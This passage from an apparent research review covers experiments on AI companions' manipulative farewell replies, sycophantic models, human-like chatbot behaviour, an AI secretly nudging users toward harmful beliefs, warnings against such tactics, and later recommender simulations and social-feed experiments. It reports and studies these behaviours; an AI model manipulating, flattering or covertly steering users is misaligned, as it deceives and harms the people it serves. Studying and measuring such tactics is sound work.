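The team then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, was told to say goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

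| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Says the chatbot needs the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60.2 |
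| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Pretends to hold the user back physically | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 73.8 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. The two the apps used most had the smallest effects, while the most effective, a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, was the fourth most common. So counting manipulative messages isn't enough to measure harm. In the human study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a model told to manipulate used manipulative cues far more often, but we can't tell from that increase alone how much more it influenced people.

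People who read the hint were no more likely to say they would quit the app than people who read the neutral reply, although they rated the hint as more manipulative. A company that monitored only complaints and cancellations might therefore never notice a problem.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the hint's effect to curiosity, and people did not report expecting more enjoyment from continuing. In a sample of people who answered the hint, everyone expressed curiosity, often by asking what the chatbot wanted to say. So some of the extra 82 seconds went to asking and getting an answer. Across all five tactics, about three quarters of the sampled people who replied said again that they were leaving.

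The comparison with the neutral reply also favored the emotional tactics, because that reply wished people a peaceful day and gave them nothing to answer. A reply that asked an ordinary question instead would show how much of the effect came from emotional pressure and how much from the chatbot keeping the conversation open.

The hint worked again in a sample of 1,160 people chosen to represent US adults. Its effect was about the same after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it did not depend on a long relationship. Participants said goodbye because the experiment required it, and people who really want to leave an app may be harder to delay.

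### Telling people they are right

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes where the forum had judged the poster at fault.

The team then ran three experiments in which an AI reply either endorsed what a person had done in a conflict (the sycophantic reply) or disapproved of it. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic reply.

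| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict of their own | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The first version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), released under the same title, contained only the first and third experiments. The second experiment, added later, repeated the main result with different people and showed that the effect was about as strong whether people believed the reply came from an AI or a person.

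The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. In the first experiment with an imagined conflict, the effect was about twice as large on feeling in the right and three times as large on willingness to repair. The experiments differed in other ways too, but studies that rely on imaginary problems, as Sabour and colleagues' did, may overstate the effects. In a real conflict, people have memories and feelings that can counteract an AI's reply.

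None of the experiments included a neutral reply, because participants often took attempts at neutrality as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving AI persuading people that they were wrong. The results show that endorsement and disapproval lead people in different directions, but not how far sycophancy moves people from where they would have ended up without advice.

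People also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return for advice. This supports Williams and colleagues' assumption that users reward a model for agreeing with them, but the experiments did not test the more extreme behaviour their model learned.

### Sounding human

A chatbot can also gain influence by seeming like a person. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured 14 human-like behaviours, including expressing emotions, claiming to have a body and building a relationship with the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 conversations with each of four language models. Three models labelled most of the behaviours, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also one of the four tested.

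For most behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came in the second to fifth turn, so a test with only one message would have missed them. Online workers who read a sample of the conversations rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots. However, as with the simulated listeners that GPT-5.4 judged, seeming human does not show that a real user would have written the same things.

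The team checked the measure with 1,101 people, who talked to an AI system that showed either many or few of these behaviours. As the measure had predicted, people perceived the system with more of them as more human-like. The comparison supports the behaviours as a group, but it doesn't show which of the 14 mattered. It also tested how people saw the system, and someone may see a chatbot as human-like without following its advice.

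### Warning people about the tactics

If a tactic works partly because people don't notice it, pointing it out should weaken it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 people who asked an AI system for advice. In every conversation, the system secretly tried to strengthen a harmful belief, for example by nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After its third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that it might be manipulating them. They could then open any reply to see the manipulative words, the tactic behind them and the hidden aim they might serve.

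People's belief in the harmful statement rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the warnings and by 3.3 points with them. The 95% interval for the difference was about 8 to 16 points. The warnings also reduced people's trust in the system's intentions, but had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow its advice.

The team offered people topics on which they had given low ratings for belief and confidence. Some of those ratings would probably have risen anyway, for the same reason as in the PersuasionTrace experiment, inflating the increase in both groups. The comparison between the groups is still fair, but the paper's headline figure of a 78% reduction depends on how much of the increase the system caused. If 3 points of the rise in each group came from choosing topics with low ratings, the warnings removed almost all of the system's influence.

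The warnings were also more accurate than a real product could manage, because they drew on the tactic and hidden aim that the system had to plan before writing each reply. When two of the authors tried to identify the tactics and aims from 100 replies alone, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). A language model's labels hardly matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). Smith and colleagues describe building a reliable detector as an open problem.

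No group talked to an honest assistant, so the experiment can't show whether warnings make people resist manipulation in particular or AI advice in general. Mistaken warnings about an honest assistant could lead people to reject good advice.

Teaching people beforehand avoids the need for a detector. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 people either watched a video about the history of AI or worked through a tutorial in which they played a language model in training. They then met an AI system that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them without a good cause, or promoted a particular hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% compared with the video (p = 0.045). If half of the video group had been persuaded, that would mean about 37% of the tutorial group. The 95% interval runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds,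 so the benefit could be very small.

Learning about the tactics or the technology reduced persuasion in these experiments. When Cheng and colleagues labelled replies as AI or human, however, knowing that an AI wrote a reply did not protect people from sycophancy. The tasks were too different for a firm conclusion, but a "written by AI" label seems unlikely to protect people on its own.

### Simulated predictions and lasting effects

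Only two of these studies used a simulation to make a prediction and then tested it on people. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that predicted which replies would be more persuasive, and Ibrahim and colleagues developed a measure that predicted which system would seem more human. Both predicted the direction correctly. De Freitas and colleagues used simulated users to find tactics in the apps, but each conversation ended with the app's reply, so the simulated users never reacted to the tactics. Sabour, Cheng, Smith and their respective colleagues did not try their tactics on simulated users before testing them on people.

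The language models that Chen and colleagues tested on Reddit arguments gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and new material. Simulated listeners with the same biases might underestimate the effects of both the emotional replies to farewells and the instruction to use facts. Researchers could easily test this for farewells by showing the same six replies to simulated users and counting the messages they send afterwards, because the human effect needed for the effect ratio has already been measured.

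There is also little evidence about whether the effects last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. That range is for the conversations as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of using facts also lasted. The experiments on hidden goals, farewells, sycophancy and warnings measured responses only during the session or straight after it.

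Sabour et al. and Smith et al. explained the manipulation to participants at the end of the session, so a later survey could not have separated the effects of hidden goals or warnings from the effects of that explanation.

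## Do recommenders tuned on simulated users perform as predicted in live tests?

Online shops and music services can run A/B tests on far more people than a laboratory could recruit, and count what they click, play or buy. Several companies have tested recommenders this way after first training or choosing them using simulated users. The simulations sometimes predicted which version would do better, but they predicted the size of the difference much less reliably.

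### From old records to a live test

Developers follow much the same steps as Dezfouli and colleagues in the two-square game. They fit a user model to records of what the company recommended and how people responded, use the model to train a recommender or choose among several, and then run the finished recommender in an A/B test.

*Virtual-Taobao* (2018), an early example, describes a simulator of Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, Taobao, fitted to hundreds of millions of customer records. One part generated customers, and another learned how customers and the platform respond to each other. The team limited how extreme the recommender's outputs could be, to reduce overfitting to the simulator. Search policies trained this way did significantly better on the real site than those trained by conventional supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples without trial and error.

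However, the simulated customers were simple. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the simulator contained no specific products. The policy received 88 numbers describing a customer and output 27 numbers describing a kind of item. The paper also objects that the policy's actions did not affect what the customer did in the next round. If so, a policy could learn what suited each customer, but not how to make customers easier to please later.

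Developers can also train one policy across many simulators that make different errors, as in the Sim2Rec method. A strategy that works on only one simulator earns little reward overall, so the policy is less likely to learn it. This doesn't protect against errors that all the simulators share, which are likely if developers fit every simulator to the same records.

### Spotify's playlist agent

In *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023) trained a program to build playlists on Spotify. A listener chooses a type of music, such as indie pop, and the program selects and orders tracks from a suitable pool. The team fitted a user model to listening sessions in which they had randomly shuffled the songs. These sessions include orders that no sensible recommender would choose, so the model has to extrapolate less.

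The model predicted how likely a listener was to finish each track, and the program's reward was the sum of these probabilities. The team built two versions of the model. The simpler one used only information about the listener and the track, while the detailed one also used the earlier tracks in the session and the listener's reactions to them. The team trained the program on the simpler version, because training on the detailed one was much harder, and used the detailed one as an independent check on the finished policies.

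The simpler model also limited what the program could learn. The simulated listener was equally likely to finish a given track wherever it came in the playlist, so the best policy was to sort the tracks by how likely the listener was to finish them. Early songs could not change how the listener reacted to later ones, so training couldn't reward the program for steering anyone's taste.

The live test lasted a week and covered 2 million users. The team compared Spotify's existing playlist generator with four policies: the trained program, a direct ranking by the user model's predictions, a ranking by similarity between listener and track, and a random order. The table shows how the first two policies compared with the existing generator, with 95% intervals in brackets.

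| Average per session | Ranking by the user model | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks finished | −2.9% (−39.4 to +33.6) | +10.2% (−26.8 to +47.1) |
| Share of started tracks finished | +10.0% (−6.5 to +26.5) | +5.4% (−14.8 to +25.6) |
| Skip rate | −5.5% (−18.8 to +7.8) | −7.8% (−23.5 to +7.9) |
| Session length | +13.1% (−12.0 to +38.1) | +8.9% (−19.0 to +36.8) |

None of these differences was significant, but the intervals are too wide to show that the systems performed equally well. Listeners with the trained program could have finished anywhere from about 25% fewer tracks to almost 50% more than listeners with the existing generator. Tomasi and colleagues, who had expected the trained program to match the user-model ranking, still treat its similarity to the existing generator as support for their approach.

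The paper also reports a strong correlation between simulated and live performance, but it is based on only four policies. The random order, which ignored the listener, did worst in both settings, and the similarity ranking did second worst. The trained program and the user-model ranking performed almost equally well in simulation, and the gap between them in the live test was small enough to be chance. The correlation therefore shows little more than that the simulator could separate two good policies from two weaker ones.

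The four points can't be used to calculate an effect ratio either, because the team took logarithms of the simulated scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. A gap between two scores therefore no longer corresponds to a number of tracks. The team also extended the trend to a fifth policy, trained on the detailed model, and predicted that it would beat the others in a live test. The paper includes no live test of this forecast, which assumes that the trend continues beyond the policies that produced it.

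### Simulated newcomers at YouTube Music

*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) reports a forecast that can be compared directly with live results. When people join YouTube Music, the app shows them a scrolling list of artists and asks them to select the ones they like. A recommendation policy decides which artists to show next. New users go through this process only once, so the company can't repeat it for someone who had a bad experience in an experiment.

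The team used two recurrent networks. One created a simulated newcomer with a location, a device and a set of favourite artists. It learned realistic sets of favourites from records of what real people had listened to in the weeks after joining. The other simulated whether the newcomer would select or skip each artist, and when they would stop. The simulated newcomers used test accounts on YouTube Music's real system, so the forecast also reflected how the new policy worked with the rest of the service. The team kept data from the test accounts apart from real users' data.

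The new policy favoured artists that each newcomer seemed likely to select. The team ran it on 200,000 simulated newcomers and about 134,000 real ones. After launching it, they compared the records of 500,000 users with the old policy's results.

| | Newcomers | Change in artists selected | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to +2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
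| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to +3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to +1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to +2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulated and live intervals overlapped on both measures, and the simulated estimates were closer to the results after launch than the live experiment's estimates were. The effect ratio was about 1.3 for the number of artists shown and about 1.2 for selections, but the selections ratio is unreliable because the true change may have been close to zero. The comparison with the launch also assumes that newcomers' behaviour would otherwise have stayed the same, since everyone in that row joined after the change.

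The narrow simulated intervals can give a false sense of certainty because they account for chance variation among simulated newcomers but not for mistakes in the user model. Hsu and colleagues point out that running more simulated users reduces only the uncertainty from chance variation. With 20 million simulated newcomers, the interval would be a tenth as wide, but any error caused by the user model would remain.

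They also say such a forecast can be trusted only if the user model's training data is reasonably varied and the new policy is not "radically different" from the policies that produced the data. They generally recommend fitting the model to records from several policies, but the model behind this forecast was fitted only to records from the previous policy. The forecast therefore depended on the new policy staying close to the previous one and on newcomers' behaviour being varied enough. A policy that had learned an unusual way to influence people would probably differ too much from the earlier policies, so its forecast would be open to extrapolation error.

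### Choosing between similar policies

Hsu and colleagues then used the simulator to choose which of three new versions of the policy to launch. They picked the one with the best simulated result, a 1.15% increase in the rate at which newcomers selected the artists they saw. In a live experiment, the increase was 2.06%, so the effect ratio (simulated to live) was about 0.6. The interval for the simulated increase included zero, and the interval for the live increase ran from 0.20% to 3.92%.

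In another test, they adjusted how much the policy valued showing a wide range of artists. It scored each artist by

chance of selection + λ × gain in coverage,

where a higher λ puts more weight on variety. The existing policy used a λ of 0.1. The team tried nine other values in simulation and ran three of them on real newcomers.

| λ | Simulated change in selections | Live change in selections |
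|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.07% | −0.12% |
| 0.05 | +0.84% | +0.75% |
| 0.2 | +2.35% | +0.79% |

The simulation ranked the three values in the same order as the live data, but it predicted an effect for the best one about three times as large as the live effect. The matching order is weak evidence, because every interval included zero and the top two values were only 0.04 points apart in the live data. For the number of artists shown, the value that gave the largest increase in the simulation was not the one that did so in the live data.

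To imitate smaller experiments, the team divided the live data into three periods. The values ranked differently in each period, and only one period's ranking matched the ranking from the full data. A large simulation may therefore be better than a small live test at comparing similar policies, provided the user model's errors are smaller than the differences between the policies.

Hsu and colleagues think a simulator that underrates a policy may do more harm than one that overrates it, because developers may discard an underrated policy without a live test. They recommend occasionally testing policies live even when they look poor in simulation. They included the λ of 0.001 partly to see whether the simulator could rule out weak candidates.

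### How much of a real effect shows up in simulation

Newer simulators use language models to predict a shopper's next action from the text or an image of a page. In *USERARENA*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared eight of these simulators with a real A/B test on a large Asian shopping platform. They ran the same two ranking policies on 10,000 simulated users, 5,000 per policy, and calculated each simulator's effect ratio from the difference in clicks per page view.

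Five of the simulators were trained specifically to simulate shoppers. For these five, the table also shows how well they predicted real shoppers' next actions and how far their overall click rate was from the real one. Both measures come from separate tests on single shopping sessions.

| Simulator | Next actions predicted correctly | Error in overall click rate | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
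| OPTD | 32% | 0.3 points | 0.713 |
| STA | 29% | 10.8 points | 0.297 |
| Customer-R1 | 31% | 2.3 points | 0.191 |
| Shop-R1 | 19% | 2.8 points | 0.162 |
| AlignUSER | 25% | 10.5 points | 0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, without special training | – | – | 0.004 |
| GPT-6-Sol, general-purpose | – | – | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna, general-purpose | – | – | 2.154 |

All eight ratios are positive, so every simulator favoured the same policy as real shoppers did. The simulated effects ranged from almost nothing to more than double the real effect. Suppose the better policy really raised clicks from 10% to 12% of page views. OPTD would show a gain of about 1.4 points, GPT-6-Luna 4.3 points and AlignUSER 0.04 points. If page views are treated as independent, the sample-size formula gives about 3,800 page views per policy to detect the real gain and about 9 million to detect the gain AlignUSER would show. A team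 using AlignUSER would probably conclude that the policies were equally good.

The closest simulator, OPTD, is the team's own method. During training, a "teacher" copy of the model receives a summary of what the shopper wanted over the whole session, and a "student" copy learns to match the teacher's predictions using only the current page and the shopper's history. All five trained simulators used the same small language model as a base, so they differ because of their training and inputs, not model size.

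Predicting ordinary behaviour was not enough to predict the effect of a change. Customer-R1 was almost as good as OPTD at predicting the next action but reproduced only a fifth of the policy effect. STA predicted the overall click rate much less accurately than Customer-R1 but came closer to the real effect. Simulated customers can match the average click rate and still respond too weakly when the recommendations improve, as in the example by Tennenholtz and colleagues.

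General-purpose models made the opposite error and exaggerated the effect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a more capable model isn't automatically a well-calibrated simulator of shoppers. Even so, GPT-6-Sol was the second closest of the eight, ahead of four simulators trained for the job. A team that only wanted to know whether a change was worth testing on people might prefer GPT-6-Sol's exaggerated effect to a barely detectable one.

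Dividing a simulator's future results by its effect ratio corrects them only if the ratio stays the same from one policy to the next, which can't be checked with a single pair of policies. At YouTube Music, the ratio was about 1.3 in one comparison and about 3 in another, although chance could explain much of that difference. Zhao and colleagues also report no margins of error for their ratios, so small differences between simulators may be due to chance.

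### Fifty-five past tests

More A/B tests would show whether a simulator is consistently right. Two papers from Woven by Toyota, a Toyota technology subsidiary, use 55 past tests on a food recommendation platform. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a simulator that learns how a website responds to its actions, then compares what a real person did with alternatives the simulator might have chosen. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, April 2026) introduced ContextSim, which gives each simulated user a daily schedule that determines when, where and why they look for a recommendation.

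In both papers, the researchers used simulators to estimate how many pages users would visit under each recommendation strategy, then compared the estimates with the real results using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ranked. In each paper, the highest correlation came from the paper's own simulator or an extended version of it, and the lead over the older simulators was statistically significant.

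A rank correlation ignores the size of effects. A simulator that exaggerated every result tenfold would still score a perfect 1, because their order would be unchanged. This may help explain why AlignUSER did well on the food platform but reproduced only 2% of the effect in the UserArena test. The tests also differed in that Zhao and colleagues rebuilt AlignUSER on a language model about a quarter of the size and measured clicks on a shopping site instead of pages visited on a food platform.

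The correlation may also partly reflect how keen the users were, not just the effect of the recommendations. The papers describe correlating the outcomes themselves, not the differences between strategies within each test. If some tests had keener users than others, a simulator could use their past activity to rank the outcomes well, even if it could not predict which strategy was better. Correlating the differences within each test would remove this advantage.

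The two papers also appear to use the same 55 tests, so the second does not independently confirm the first. For ContextSim, the researchers gave each simulated user only information from before the test, which prevents the most obvious kind of data leak. But they were developing simulators for tests that had already finished, so forecasts published before new tests begin would be more convincing.

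The ContextSim paper goes a step further and reports what happened when the team used simulators to choose a recommender's settings and then deployed them:

| How the team chose the settings | Share of items viewed | Items liked | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing settings | 52.1% | 5.44 | 3.82 |
| Accuracy on old records | 53.5% | 5.52 | 3.86 |
| SimUSER, an older simulator | 56.1% | 5.80 | 4.09 |
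| ContextSim | 58.9% | 6.12 | 4.24 |

The settings chosen with ContextSim did best on every measure. The paper says these figures come from real logs after deployment, but it doesn't say whether users were randomly assigned to the different settings, so changes in the users or the season may have contributed. It also gives no simulated figures for the same settings, so we can't calculate a ratio between the simulated and live effects.

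Some papers use the term "A/B test" for experiments without any real users. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models browse an imitation film website and compared their clicks with results labelled "Real-World", which measure how well each recommender predicted choices in an existing dataset of film ratings. The simulated users ranked the recommenders in the same order as those results, with a random recommender last. This shows that the simulation agrees with old records, but not that it predicts how people would respond to a new system.

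### Whether users' tastes changed

The live tests in this section measured clicks, completed tracks, selected artists and visited pages. They can show that a policy trained or chosen in simulation also affects real behaviour, but not whether it changed what people wanted. Even if Spotify's trained program had clearly increased the number of tracks that people finished, a week of completion counts could not show whether it had found music they already liked or accustomed them to music that was easy to keep playing.

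Most of the simulated users could not have revealed a preference shift either. Spotify's simpler listener reacted to each track separately. YouTube Music's newcomers could lose patience, but their favourite artists were fixed before the first suggestion. Bougie and colleagues acknowledge in the ContextSim paper that simulators for longer use may need evolving preferences, especially if developers use them to train policies that influence users over time. A simulator with fixed preferences could predict every click correctly and still fail to show that a policy was changing people's tastes.

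The records used to build simulators may already contain some of this influence. Hsu and colleagues inferred newcomers' true tastes from what they played in the weeks after joining, while YouTube Music was recommending music to them. The team expects the effect to fade as people search and explore for themselves. If some of it remains, the simulator treats tastes that the service helped create as tastes people had before joining.

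To look for a preference shift, a company could follow an ordinary A/B test with the kind of comparison that *Constructive Alignment* proposes. It would give both groups the same recommendations for several weeks, chosen without using anything they did during the test. It could also survey both groups, as researchers have done in experiments on the political attitudes of social media users.

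## Do changes to live feeds shift attitudes?

Many people read a social media feed every day for years, so even a weak influence on their attitudes could add up. Platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained to maximise engagement changed its users' tastes. If ranking by engagement also shifts political attitudes, changing the ranking should shift them too. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of real users. Some experiments found no effect, and the others found small effects.

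### What simulations predict

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a social network of 500 users simulated by GPT-4o-mini. They based each user on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from strangers.

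The simulated users soon sorted themselves by party, and only about 8% of follows linked users with different affiliations. The most-followed tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers than moderate ones (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform. When strangers' posts appeared in chronological order instead of by popularity, followers were spread much more evenly, but cross-party follows didn't increase, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Bridging, which promotes posts that show empathy and reasoning, raised the share of cross-party follows to about 13% and weakened that link. Showing people more posts from the other party had little effect. The changes were more extreme than a company would probably make, so the researchers treat the effects as upper limits.

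The simulation therefore predicts that changing the feed will do little to bring the parties together. But it measured who followed and reposted whom, not whether anyone's views changed. It also changed the feed for every user at once, whereas experiments on people usually change it for a small fraction of a platform's users.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) directly compares a simulation with a study of people. In the simulation, 13,835 language-model agents read and reacted to real posts from X (formerly Twitter). Adding verified news to their feeds made them engage with news more. A comparable study of people had found an effect in the same direction and of similar size, after adjusting for how much news each study added. This is encouraging for the simulator, but engagement with news is again a measure of behaviour, not attitudes.

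### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments on people took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), studied 23,377 consenting Facebook users. For three months, half of them saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. The share of such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2%.

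Posts from the other side replaced less than half of what was removed, and posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced the rest. People also saw fewer uncivil posts. However, none of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD on all eight, and most estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero.

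In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues report moving some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months. People saw far less political news and knew less about the news, but their attitudes again stayed much the same.

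### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Critics later pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the chronological-feed experiment. Meta intended these changes to make untrustworthy news less visible around the election, and the paper by Guess and colleagues did not report them. *Science*, which published the paper, said in an editorial that the changes may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

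Random assignment still made the two groups comparable, but the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. This casts the most doubt on the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content, because Meta was temporarily removing such content from the algorithmic feed. The result for attitudes is less directly affected, though Facebook's ordinary algorithm might have had an effect that the emergency version did not. The experiment on like-minded sources ran during the same weeks, but both of its groups had algorithmic feeds, so the emergency changes should have affected them about equally.

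The researchers' independence is also in dispute. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, an account by a New York University research centre, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of the project's researchers, objects that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers and data. For example, Nyhan and colleagues used an internal Facebook classifier to decide which sources were like-minded. An error in that classifier would have weakened the change they were testing, and outsiders would have struggled to find it.

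### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can reorder a live feed without the platform's help by using a browser extension that intercepts the posts sent to someone's computer, passes them to the researchers' server, and displays them in a new order. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X during the 2024 election campaign.

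The researchers had a language model score political posts on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence. A post that showed at least four of the signs counted as hostile. The experiment lasted ten days, with the feeds left unchanged for the first three. In one trial, with 727 people, the researchers then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of half the participants. In the other, with 529 people, they added hostile posts that matched the participant's political leaning to half the participants' feeds.

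People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Short surveys inside the feed found similar effects, as well as changes in anger and sadness. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended. That survey came too soon to show whether the changes in warmth lasted.

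The two effects were about the same size, although the first trial changed feeds much more than the second. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The first trial removed 91% of the hostile posts, or roughly 15 a day, while the second increased them by 23%, or roughly four a day. Adding hostile posts may have a larger effect per post than removing them, but both intervals are wide, so the difference could be due to chance.

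Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which they had selected through a competition among researchers:

- promote bridging posts
- promote bridging posts and demote toxic ones
- replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about the parties
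- replace political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties
- add news from reliable and politically varied sources.

Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Affective polarisation in the US has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction is equivalent to about two and a half years' growth. The alternatives had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

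The evidence for even this small effect is not strong. It only just passed the 5% significance threshold, and it was one of ten main outcomes. All five alternatives pointed towards less polarisation, but these results are not independent, because the researchers compared them all with the same control group. If that group became more polarised by chance, every alternative would seem to help.

One of the alternatives closely matches a change that Larooij and Törnberg simulated. Both teams promoted posts using bridging scores from Perspective, a Google tool for classifying comments. The simulation predicted modestly more contact between the parties. In the experiment on people, promoting bridging posts alone did not significantly reduce polarisation, but also demoting toxic posts reduced it by 0.042 SD. The difference between these two results could be due to chance. Both studies suggest at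 most a modest benefit, but we can't calculate an effect ratio because the simulation measured follows and the experiment measured feelings.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues tested rankings designed by researchers, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking algorithm X was using in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The team paid 4,965 US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, then surveyed them.

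Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one scored 0.12 SD higher on a combined measure of conservative views on policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, but the study had too few participants to compare subgroups reliably.

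Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this. Among the 3,759 people who had been using the algorithmic feed, those who moved to the chronological one scored 0.017 SD higher on the same measure than those who stayed, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the result would have been about −0.12. That is well outside the interval, so a small sample can't explain the lack of an effect.

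One possible explanation is that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did, and people who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. If they later switch it off, they still see those activists, because a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts. This could also explain why a chronological feed had no detectable effect on attitudes in Meta's experiment, since those users had already spent time with the algorithm. In a 2018 experiment, people who stopped using Facebook entirely, and so no longer saw posts there from accounts they followed, became less polarised. A similar experiment during the 2020 election found a fall in votes for Trump, but it did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

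The two groups of X users also differed before the experiment. Those on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much control they wanted over what they read. A cleaner test would randomly assign new users to one feed or the other and later switch half of each group.

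These results also conflict somewhat with the simulation by Larooij and Törnberg, in which a chronological feed gave partisan users more influence relative to others. On X, the algorithmic feed instead helped political activists gain followers. The comparison is loose because the simulation had no ranking system like X's, and activists are not necessarily more extreme than other partisans.

### A feed built for engagement

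X's algorithm does more than maximise engagement, and outsiders can't fully control or inspect it. So William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets people choose or create ranking algorithms. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), they assigned 2,000 US users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed them in chronological order, and the third limited the influence of extreme users.

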